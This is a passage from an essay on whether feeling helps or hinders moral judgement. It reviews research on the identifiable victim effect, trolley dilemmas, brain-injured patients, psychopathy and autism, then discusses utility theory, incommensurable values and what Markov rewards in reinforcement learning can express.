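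The best-known evidence for this sort of bias comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for filling in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people tend to react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. These were the average donations:

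| | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, with 159 people, those who read about Rokia alone gave an average of $2.38, those who read only the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding information about millions of other hungry children to Rokia's story therefore made people give less.

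Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for a single victim without creating sympathy for large numbers of victims. If they are right, this is also a problem for Bloom and Sunstein, because people who set their feelings aside may not replace them with a proportionate concern for everyone. But the evidence that sympathy caused the difference in donations was indirect. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

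The effect is now in doubt. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the two experiments and found no sign of it. Whether the victim was identified explained almost none of the variation in donations (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%). FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of a public database of replications, lists no other attempt. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier survey of 41 results, which had found a weak average correlation of 0.05. The estimate fell to 0.002 after they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

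A replication with 1,835 participants also failed to reproduce the result of a related experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov. Both replications asked about imaginary donations, while the first experiments with Rokia used real money, and that difference could have hidden a real effect. Still, the original figures are not an established fact about human sympathy.

This weakens one of the best-known arguments against trusting sympathy, but it doesn't show that sympathy tracks the number of people in need. In the larger replication, people would give about as much to save one sick child as to save eight, although $500,000 would have paid to treat either the one child or all eight.

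### Writing fairness into the formula

Sunstein's followers could accept that consent matters and simply add it to the calculation. Suppose the official gives each site a score and picks the lowest:

score = expected deaths + w × expected deaths among people who neither agreed nor benefit

The weight w sets how much worse it is to impose a risk than to let people accept it. If w is 0.5, the north site scores 4 and the south site scores 4 + 0.5 × 4, or 6. An official with no feelings would now choose the north. She would also treat every later case the same way, including those in towns too small or quiet to provoke indignation.

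The weight doesn't matter while the expected deaths are equal, as long as it is above zero. It does matter if the south site is safer. Suppose the plant would cause only 3 expected deaths there. With w at 0.5, the south scores 4.5 and the official still chooses the north, accepting one more expected death to avoid imposing the risk. With w at 0.2, the south scores 3.6 and wins. The choice changes when w is one third, and indignation doesn't come with a number attached, so somebody has to decide which side of that line is right. (Whether fairness can always be a term in such a sum is a further dispute.)

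The formula also depends on what its designers count as agreement. A third site might have 3.9 expected deaths and residents who voted for the plant after the company hid its accident record from them. Someone who learns this may feel indignant, and then ask whether the vote was consent at all. The designers could add a condition about honest information, and the formula would apply it more evenly than an angry crowd could. Dawes similarly left experts to choose the relevant facts and a formula to combine them. But if nobody raises the question, the third site wins with a score of 3.9 and no penalty for unfairness.

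## Do people who feel less make better moral judgements?

Indignation can lead an official to ask whether residents agreed to a risk, but strong feeling might also stop people from choosing the lesser harm. Psychologists have tested this mostly with two stories about a runaway trolley (tram), based on cases that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous.

### The switch and the footbridge

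In the switch dilemma, you are driving a trolley that is about to kill five workmen. You can hit a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, you are on a bridge above the track, next to a very large stranger. You can save the five only by pushing him onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five.

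In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2013) explains the difference with a dual-process account, comparing the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible, and the manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is flexible but inefficient. On this account, the thought of pushing someone triggers a gut reaction that usually overrides the calculation that five deaths are worse than one. Hitting a switch doesn't trigger that reaction, so people follow the calculation.

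Utilitarian judgements favour whatever does the most good overall, while deontological judgements hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Berker (2009) points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that Greene reverses the usual picture, in which deontological theories such as Kant's rest on reason and utilitarian theories rest on sentiment.

Greene and colleagues tested the account by scanning people's brains while they responded to about 60 dilemmas. "Personal" dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion, and "impersonal" ones like the switch produced more in regions associated with abstract reasoning. People who approved of the personal harms took longer to answer than those who disapproved (6.8 seconds on average against 5.0), as if they first had to overcome a feeling.

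The difference in timing was an artefact of including some very easy personal dilemmas, such as whether to push a hated boss off a building. Suppose ten people each take 7 seconds over a hard dilemma and split evenly, then all answer "no" to an easy one in 3 seconds. The "yes" answers average 7 seconds and the "no" answers 4.3, even though both answers to the hard dilemma took equally long. When Greene and colleagues dropped the easy cases, they found no reliable difference. Berker also notes that one region associated with emotion was more active when people gave utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, which doesn't fit a simple contest between feeling and calculation.

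Some people may also refuse to push because they doubt it would work. A utilitarian should push only if the chance of stopping the trolley is above 20%, since below that the expected number of lives saved is less than the one lost. In a 2009 study by Greene and colleagues, people who would not assume the plan was certain to work were more likely to condemn pushing.

But the reluctance to use force on someone is real. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues repeated part of that study with more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. Across cultures, people were less willing to approve of a sacrifice that required physical force.

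### Patients who would push the stranger

A brain scan can show that emotion accompanies a judgement, but not that emotion causes it. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) therefore studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region Elliot's tumour had damaged, in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. All six had weak skin responses to disturbing pictures and impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt, severely in five cases. The study compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

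Everyone answered 50 questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen of these had no moral content, and the patients answered them much like everyone else. The other 32 gave these results:

| Kind of dilemma | Number | Example | Patients' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people towards one | No significant difference from the other groups |
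| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All said no, like nearly everyone else |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | Yes more often than either group, in all 13 dilemmas |

In the high-conflict dilemmas, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If healthy people said yes to a dilemma half the time, the first ratio would mean that patients said yes about 82% of the time.

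The low-conflict dilemmas show that the patients hadn't become indifferent to killing. The patients rejected every act in these dilemmas, which independent raters found about as emotional as the acts in the high-conflict ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on two rules they still knew, one against harming people and one in favour of the greatest overall welfare. The answer is easy when only the first rule applies. If the two conflict, a feeling that the patients lack usually leads healthy people to reject the harm.

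The study included only six patients, and Berker cites critics who pointed out that their brain damage affected not only regions involved in emotion but also one that Greene had linked to utilitarian reasoning. The patients were also asked what they would do, which may differ from what they thought was right.

But the same pattern has appeared in other patients. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies that found it in people with frontal injuries or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes. In one of them, patients with ventromedial damage also had weaker skin responses when they faced personal dilemmas.

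Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and imagining scenes. These patients accepted fewer sacrifices than healthy people and had stronger skin responses. This fits the idea that feeling makes people less willing to accept sacrifices, though the study doesn't show which group judged better.

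### The same patients turn down money

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. If the patients with ventromedial damage decided by calculation alone, without emotion, they should accept any offer above zero. This holds whether they care only about their own money or are utilitarians, because rejecting the offer leaves them with nothing and destroys the whole sum.

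Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, gave patients with this damage 22 proposals for dividing $10. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. Koenigs and Tranel attributed this to poor control of emotion. In their view, the injury reduces feelings such as compassion and guilt but leaves people quick to anger when provoked.

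Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (2009), found the same extra rejections in seven patients, but their results count against anger as the explanation. The patients said they were no angrier than other players, and the researchers measured skin responses to unfair offers in five of them and found these unusually weak. The patients also rejected a computer's random offers as often as a person's, whereas healthy people rejected the computer's less often. When the proposer handed over the offered cash in an envelope, the patients no longer rejected significantly more offers than other players.

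Moretti and colleagues conclude that the injury weakens the appeal of money shown only as a number on a screen. With only seven patients, the experiment could have missed a smaller difference that remained when participants could see the cash. It also can't separate the effect of seeing the money from the effect of getting it sooner. Still, the result suggests that feeling can help people act in their own interest, because without it an abstract gain doesn't seem worth having.

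A further study asked how much such patients mind unequal outcomes. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* fitted a model to the choices of six patients. In a standard model of this kind, a division of money is worth

own share − e × (how far one is behind) − g × (how far one is ahead)

The weights e and g stand for envy and guilt. Accepting $2 when the other player gets $8 is worth 2 − 6e, so a player rejects it if e is above one third. For a player who can divide $10 freely, keeping it all is worth 10 − 10g and sharing equally is worth 5, so sharing is better if g is above one half. The patients gave away less than healthy people, were less trustworthy and had an unusually low weight for guilt. This is very different from the utilitarian ideal of counting everyone's welfare equally.

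*The role of social cognition in decision making*, a 2008 review, adds that the games involved real money while the dilemmas had no consequences, so nobody knows what the patients would do in a real footbridge dilemma. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, still consider it unclear whether one mechanism explains both the economic and social problems that follow this injury.

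### Should we trust the reluctance to push?

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have argued that the feeling that stops most people from pushing deserves less trust than the calculation it overrides. Singer made this case in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He uses a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who sleep together once, using two forms of contraception and suffering no harm. Most people say at once that this was wrong and mention inbreeding or emotional damage. When reminded that the story rules these out, many give up the reasons but keep the judgement. Singer thinks that much of everyday morality works this way, and that a moral theory therefore need not fit our intuitions as a scientific theory must fit its data.

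Berker reconstructs the argument about the trolley roughly as follows:

1. People refuse to push because their emotions respond to harm that is "up close and personal".
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
3. The refusal is therefore a response to something morally irrelevant, and we should give it less weight than the utilitarian judgement.

Singer defends the second step by asking why it should matter whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in one that became possible only in the last two centuries. Our ancestors lived with hitting and strangling but not with railway switches, so we may have evolved to feel alarm only at the first kind of violence.

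Berker's main objection is that the neuroscience is irrelevant to the argument. The first step needs only a claim about which features of a case people respond to, and the argument would be just as good if the response involved no emotion. The second step is a moral claim, which no brain scan can support. Rejecting a judgement merely because it is emotional assumes that emotions can't detect what matters, which philosophers who treat emotions as perceptions of value deny. Appealing to evolution doesn't help either, since evolution presumably also shaped our ability to add up lives.

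The first step may also be false. Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can push the tray to swing them to safety, but it will crush a bystander. This harm is close and physical, yet Kamm judges it permissible. The use of the stranger as a tool may not explain why people object to the footbridge either, because Singer reports that most people accept a case in which a switch sends the trolley round a loop where a large man's body will stop it. It is hard to say that what people are responding to is irrelevant until somebody identifies it.

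Berker also finds it awkward to cite the brain-injured patients in support of the dual-process account and then urge everyone to judge more like them, since many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives. This makes them poor models of judgement in general, but it doesn't refute Greene, because someone who manages their own life badly can still judge a trolley problem correctly.

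Greene called Berker's critique thoughtful in his unfinished *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), and later developed an argument that relies more on the science. According to *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020), Greene thinks we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar, because a gut reaction is reliable only if evolution, culture or experience has trained it on similar cases. Psychology and neuroscience can help by showing which judgements come from gut reactions.

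This is a better argument, but it is more persuasive for some problems than for others. Our ancestors never had to decide where to build a chemical plant, but pushing someone to his death is one of the oldest kinds of harm, even though the trolley scenario is new. The two modes are not fixed, either. Big Questions Online's *Do Emotions Help or Hinder Moral Actions?* argues that people can gradually retrain their emotional reactions by reflecting on them, so an automatic response may reflect a good deal of earlier reasoning. Greene himself says that good moral judgement needs both modes.

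### Caring about the five, or not about the one

Someone may be willing to push because she reasons her way past a strong feeling or because she has little feeling to overcome. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* finds evidence for both. People with better working memory give more utilitarian answers, and so do people with less concern for others' suffering. In *Cold or calculating?*, a brain-imaging study from 2013, utilitarian answers were associated with reduced activity in a region that the researchers linked to aversion to harming people.

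In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro published a study in which people answered sacrificial dilemmas and personality questionnaires. Those who more often gave the utilitarian answer, which was to accept the sacrifice, tended to score higher for psychopathic traits, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and a sense that life is meaningless. If the utilitarian answer is always correct, the people with the best moral judgement in this study were ones most of us would not want in charge. Bartels and Pizarro objected to treating these answers as a measure of good moral judgement. They did not conclude that utilitarianism is false, since bad people can give right answers.

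In 2015, Guy Kahane and colleagues found no sign that people who would sacrifice one person to save five care more about the good of everyone. In one study, those who approved of more such sacrifices gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. In others, participants' answers to the dilemmas were unrelated to whether they thought people should make sacrifices of their own to help distant strangers.

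In 2018 Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues turned this into a questionnaire with two scores. "Instrumental harm" is the willingness to harm some people in order to help more, and "impartial beneficence" is the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally. A consistent utilitarian would score high on both, but in ordinary people the two were only weakly related. People with more psychopathic traits tended to be more accepting of instrumental harm, while those with more empathic concern tended to score higher on impartial beneficence.

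People who feel less for others may find it easier to sacrifice someone, but this doesn't make them fairer. In the typical dilemma, the harmful act always saves more people, so a person who accepts it may be sensitive to the consequences, unmoved by the rule against killing, or simply more inclined to act than to stand by. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a method that can separate these possibilities by varying the dilemmas. In some versions the harm would do more damage than good, so someone who still accepts it isn't maximising overall welfare. In others the rule requires action instead of forbidding it.

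### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. If moral sense depends on feeling for other people, psychopaths should have trouble both recognising moral wrongs and avoiding them.

In the usual test, people judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but say that hitting someone would still be wrong. They distinguish breaking a convention from doing a moral wrong. In 1995 James Blair gave the test to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders in secure hospitals, and the psychopaths did not make this distinction.

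Blair attributed the failure to a lack of empathy, but the psychopaths treated breaches of the rules as if they were as wrong as hitting. People who don't care about victims might be expected to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting as only a breach of the rules. Blair suggested that the psychopaths may have wanted to show how much they had reformed, in which case the test measured what they thought would impress the staff.

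Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in 2012. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked the prisoners to sort the acts, so they could no longer call everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. This is the stronger study because it had a larger sample and a better design. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

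Other studies of offenders had similar results. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* describes work by Maaike Cima and colleagues in which psychopathic offenders judged personal and impersonal dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. Cima's team thought that psychopaths know society's rules but don't act on them. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy was only weakly related to unusual moral judgements, with average correlations below 0.2.

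Averages may hide opposite effects. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study, different components of psychopathy were related to sacrificial choices in contrasting ways, which might explain why earlier studies disagreed. The standard dilemmas can also fail to detect a lack of feeling. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can answer them from general knowledge, without feeling anything for the victim. Psychopathic traits made more difference when participants answered separate questions about frightening people.

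Knowing that others consider an act wrong is also different from finding it wrong oneself. In a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, researchers asked some people whether an act was acceptable to them and others whether society would find it acceptable. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. Overall, though, the evidence suggests that weak feeling for others impairs moral knowledge less than it impairs the motivation to act on it.

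### Conscientious without much empathy?

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that morality doesn't need empathy, using autism as her main example. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that affects communication and social interaction, and often involves intense interests and unusual sensitivity to things like noise. Autistic people vary widely, but many have difficulty telling what non-autistic people think or feel, and non-autistic people often misread them too.

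Kennett reasoned that if empathy were the source of moral concern, people with less of it should be less moral. This seems true of psychopaths. But she thought autistic people also had reduced empathy, and many of them are conscientious. Some describe working out explicitly what others seem to grasp intuitively, because they want to treat people properly. Kennett concluded that psychopaths lack a concern to act on good reasons, which she regarded as the core of moral motivation. Her conscientious autistic person resembles Kant's man of cold temperament.

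Later research has weakened her premise that autistic people lack empathy in the relevant sense. Understanding what someone feels is different from caring about it. An autistic man may not notice that a colleague is upset, but be very concerned once she tells him. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. The first group could tell what others were thinking but cared less about their distress, while the autistic boys cared but had more trouble telling what others were thinking. Blair had also found in the 1990s that autistic children reacted physically to pictures of people in distress and could tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The philosopher Shaun Nichols therefore argued that autistic people's moral judgement could rest on ordinary concern for others.

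Some autistic people report weaker emotional responses, but autism may not be the reason. Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings, is more common among autistic people, but many don't have it and many non-autistic people do. Indrajeet Patil and colleagues found in 2016 that autistic adults judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other adults did. Alexithymia was associated with more willingness to sacrifice someone and less concern for the victim, while autistic traits themselves were associated with less willingness to do so.

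In a different reply to Kennett in 2008, Victoria McGeer accepted that autistic people may reach moral conclusions by explicit reasoning, but doubted that reason alone moves them. Some of the autistic writers she discusses are passionately attached to order and consistency, and are distressed when people break rules or treat others unequally. McGeer sees this attachment as another emotional source of morality, distinct from sympathy. Followers of Hume and of Kant would disagree with each other about whether it is just another passion, as they do about the cold man's sense of duty.

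A 2021 experiment by Yang Hu and colleagues shows how strong such a commitment can be. Participants could earn money only if a cause they considered immoral also received some. Autistic adults refused more often than non-autistic adults, even when nobody was watching. The researchers interpreted this partly as inflexibility, but most people would also call refusing a private bribe integrity. The result supports Kennett's claim that a conscience need not depend on reading other people's feelings well. However, neither the experiment nor her own examples include anyone who did right without caring about anything.

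## Can everything that matters be put into one function?

The autistic adults who turned down money because a bad cause would also profit may have valued a clean conscience more than the payment offered, in which case a large enough payment would have changed their minds. Or they may have been unwilling to give up a clean conscience for any amount. A formula like the official's, which adds a weighted penalty for unfairness to a count of deaths, describes only people who would accept a large enough payment. The usual defence of such formulas begins with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

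### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In the table, A ≾ B means that a person considers B at least as good as A, A ~ B means that she considers them equally good, and {pA, (1 − p)C} is a lottery with probability p of A and otherwise C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these four axioms:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
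|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≾ B or B ≾ A | She can rank any two options, even if only as equals |
| Transitivity | If A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C | Her rankings never go round in a circle |
| Continuity | If A ≾ B ≾ C, then for some p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ~ B | Some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle option |
| Independence | If A ≾ B, then {pA, (1 − p)C} ≾ {pB, (1 − p)C} | Mixing both options with the same chance of the same third outcome doesn't change their order |

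If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof builds this function from her rankings. For example, a patient might rank full recovery above life on dialysis, and life on dialysis above death. We score death 0 and recovery 1, then ask what chance of recovery, with death as the alternative, she would consider as good as certain dialysis. If she says three quarters, dialysis scores 0.75. By independence, we can replace dialysis with that gamble in any lottery, so an even chance of dialysis or death scores 0.375.

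The axioms have some appeal. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might pay a pound to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to get A back. She would then own what she started with and be £3 poorer. Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Few people would say they'd risk their lives for $10, but plenty would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

However, the theorem starts with someone who can already rank every lottery, and shows that a function can summarise her rankings. It doesn't show that she uses the function to decide, or that the designer of a machine should write down a function first and accept whatever preferences follow. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that theorems of this kind cannot justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility. Consistency is also easy to achieve. An official who always picks the site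 with more left-handed residents nearby satisfies all four axioms.

The theorem also gives no way to add up several people's utilities. Two patients may both answer "three quarters", although one finds the difference between death and recovery enormous and the other, who is old and tired, finds it small. Each patient's scale has its own zero and unit, so anyone who adds their scores must also judge how the scales compare.

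### A small pay rise

Completeness is the axiom that matters most for the idea of a single function. It requires a person to rank, for example, two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Some economists define a preference as whatever a person chooses, and completeness then holds automatically, because she has to do something. But most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that explains the choice, and people can choose without having made that judgement.

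The small-improvement argument is meant to show that completeness can fail even when someone thinks carefully. A student choosing between a career in law and one in graphic design judges that neither is better. The law firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. The new offer is clearly better than the old one, so if the two careers had been exactly equal, law would now be better than design. She still doesn't think it is, so the careers were not equal, even though neither was better.

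No single score for each option can fit these judgements. If law and design both score 6, the improved law job must score more than 6 and so be better than design. If their scores differ, one was better even before the improvement. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability, the lack of a common scale for measuring two values.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, thinks we can still compare the two careers. She calls such options "on a par": each is better in some respects, neither is at least as good as the other overall, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, reports her view that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Parity is a fourth possibility, and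 a more radical idea than Derek Parfit's "imprecise comparability". As Chang explains in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Parfit's idea gives up only the assumption that units can always measure how much better one thing is than another.

One reply is that the student simply doesn't know which career is better. Another, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Either could explain why the pay rise settles nothing. Suppose she scores law 8 for pay and 3 for creativity, scores design 4 and 8, and thinks pay should count for somewhere between 40% and 70% of the total:

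| Weight on pay | Law | Law after the rise (pay score 8.2) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.00 | 5.08 | 6.40 |
| 70% | 6.50 | 6.64 | 5.20 |

Design ranks higher at one end of the range of weights and law at the other, with or without the rise. If the problem is ignorance, one weight in the range is correct and the student hasn't found it. If the problem is vagueness, the meaning of "better" doesn't determine a single weight. If Chang is right, the student may not have overlooked anything.

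Chang answers the charge of ignorance with the example of someone who sips a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. She presumably knows which tastes better to her, if either does, yet she may find neither better, even after the tea becomes slightly more fragrant. Chang also argues that tossing a coin would be permissible if the options were merely uncertain or vague, whereas in a hard choice the way the options compare never makes it permissible. The coffee example is the better argument, because tossing a coin seems acceptable for coffee and tea, although they are supposed to be on a par, and reckless for an uncertain career choice when more research might help. People may object to the coin because of what is at stake.

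Chang thinks machines that make choices for us should recognise hard choices and bring in a human. In her view, people can settle such a choice by commitment. By committing herself to philosophy, someone gains a reason to be a philosopher rather than a lawyer. Cherwell reports Chang's view that machines can't exercise this power for us.

If the student doesn't know enough to compare the careers, a machine advising her should look for more evidence. If "better" is vague, its designers could reasonably settle on one weight and keep to it. If the careers are on a par, it should leave the commitment to her. In all three cases, showing her the table would be more honest than giving her a single score. But a machine that leaves the ranking open also needs to remember which options it has given up. Otherwise it might swap the improved law job for design, since neither is better, and later swap design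 for the original law job for the same reason, leaving her £500 a year worse off. The machine can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up.

A machine that has to act at once can't leave the weights open, and its behaviour will imply some. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, proposes working backwards from a machine's decisions to those weights. Suppose a car brakes whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that the object ahead is a person. At exactly 1%, the two possible mistakes must balance:

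0.01 × harm of hitting someone = 0.99 × cost of a needless stop

The car's weights therefore make hitting someone only 99 times as bad as stopping for a plastic bag. Bontempi reasons that a passenger who accepts how the car drives has implicitly accepted its weights. That inference is too hasty, because the passenger may never have seen the figure. But the figure is useful to tell her, and it shows that declining to put a number on life doesn't stop the car from using one.

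### What people won't trade

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the single ranking for another reason in "Rational Fools" (1977). He distinguished sympathy, where the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill and you will feel better when it stops, from commitment, where it doesn't make you any worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it. Economists expected one ranking to describe a person's welfare, her choices and her view of what ought to happen, and Sen thought that anyone for whom these never differed would be a fool. He proposed that people also rank their rankings, as someone does when she acts on selfish preferences but wishes she had better ones.

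This objection is strong against treating utility as personal welfare but weaker against the von Neumann–Morgenstern function, which can represent unselfish preferences.

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that things differ in how we should value them as well as how much. We use tools, admire paintings, respect strangers and love friends. Suppose a man skips a friend's funeral for £500 but would have gone if the offer had been £400. His mistake is putting a price on the friendship at all, not setting it too low. Anderson accepts that people have to divide their time between friends and paid work, but she denies that such choices must rest on a common measure of value.

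Bernard Williams worried about what calculation does to the person who decides. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. If only the family's income and the number of weapons count, George should accept. Williams objected that this treats the convictions George has built his life around as one more input, which someone else's zeal can outweigh. Counting George's misery would not do much to answer the objection, since he would be miserable only because he thinks the work is wrong.

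Some duties seem to forbid trade-offs. If killing an innocent person counts as minus a million points, a benefit of a million and one will justify it. To prevent that, we could rank options by the risk of killing and use everything else only to break ties. But this violates continuity and has strange results when outcomes are uncertain. Every ambulance journey carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian, so the driver would have to stay at the station whatever her patient needed. Ignoring small risks also causes a problem. With a limit of 1%, two separate acts that each carry a 0.8% risk are allowed, but a single plan to do both is forbidden because its risk is about 1.6%.

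### Rewriting a duty as a goal

Defenders of the single function reply that it can include any of these concerns if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. Sen's essay illustrates this with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen. The complaint makes sense if we treat a small apple taken out of politeness as a different outcome from a small apple left behind by a greedy friend.

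Philosophers call this strategy consequentialising. Another of Williams's characters, Jim, comes across a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers but will free nineteen if Jim shoots one. We can express Jim's duty not to kill as part of a score:

score = −(deaths) − k × (killings by Jim)

Shooting scores −1 − k and refusing scores −20, so Jim should refuse if k is above 19. (Williams himself thought that Jim should probably shoot, but that it was not obvious.)

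The rewriting works only if the penalty is for killings by Jim. If it covered killings by anyone, refusing would score −20 − 20k and he should always shoot. So a designer who gives a thousand machines this duty gives them a thousand different goals instead of a shared one. Each machine would refuse to kill one person even to stop another machine from killing twenty, though that may be the right behaviour.

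The freedom to redescribe outcomes can also make the theory empty. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 with a 33% chance, $2,400 with a 66% chance and nothing otherwise. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second means the opposite. These preferences, known as the Allais paradox, violate independence. The contradiction disappears if winning nothing after giving up a certain $2,400 is described as a different, worse outcome, because the person will regret her choice.

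Regret is real, so this may be a fair description. But by the same move, we could call the person who paid £3 to end up back with A consistent, if we say that the A she got in exchange for C is different from the A she began with. If every such difference counts, no choice can violate the axioms, and we can't predict anything someone will do from knowing that she maximises utility.

Somebody has to choose the weight k, as with the official's penalty for unfairness. The total can also leave out reasons that still matter. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe someone who saves a drowning child and so breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner. Saving the child is plainly right, but the promise still explains why the rescuer feels she should apologise, and a program that keeps only the total has lost that information.

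### What a machine's reward can express

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a number it receives after each step. Designers usually make it a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. This makes some duties hard to include, because whether someone is breaking a promise depends on what they said before.

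Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the program's position. A hospital rota can have the same problem. Suppose a program assigns the Saturday and Sunday night shifts to Ana or Ben. Each should work once, in either order. The program gets a reward for each night's choice, and the total scores of the four possible rotas satisfy this equation:

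(Ana, Ben) + (Ben, Ana) = (Ana, Ana) + (Ben, Ben)

Both sides contain the same four rewards, one for each doctor on each night. The two fair rotas therefore can't both score higher than the two unfair ones, whatever rewards the designer picks.

The problem disappears if Sunday's state includes who worked on Saturday, because the designer can then reward choosing the other doctor. So the proof shows that the state has to contain whatever fairness depends on, not that numbers can't capture fairness. This can require much more computation, since tracking 20 yes-or-no facts about the past multiplies the number of states by more than a million.

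Abel and colleagues also devised algorithms that find a suitable reward for a task in any finite environment, or report that none exists. They tested random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, no reward could express some of the tasks. Even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, so a designer needs to know where the machine will operate.

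Designers can always make one fixed way of behaving, or policy, optimal by rewarding the program for following it, but they must already know what the program should do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore set a harder test. They require the reward to rank all possible policies correctly, because programs often fail to find the best one. They proved that a single Markov reward can do this for several objectives only if the intended ranking matches a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, that rules out giving one objective strict priority, judging a policy by its worst score on any objective, and maximising one objective once another has reached a required minimum.

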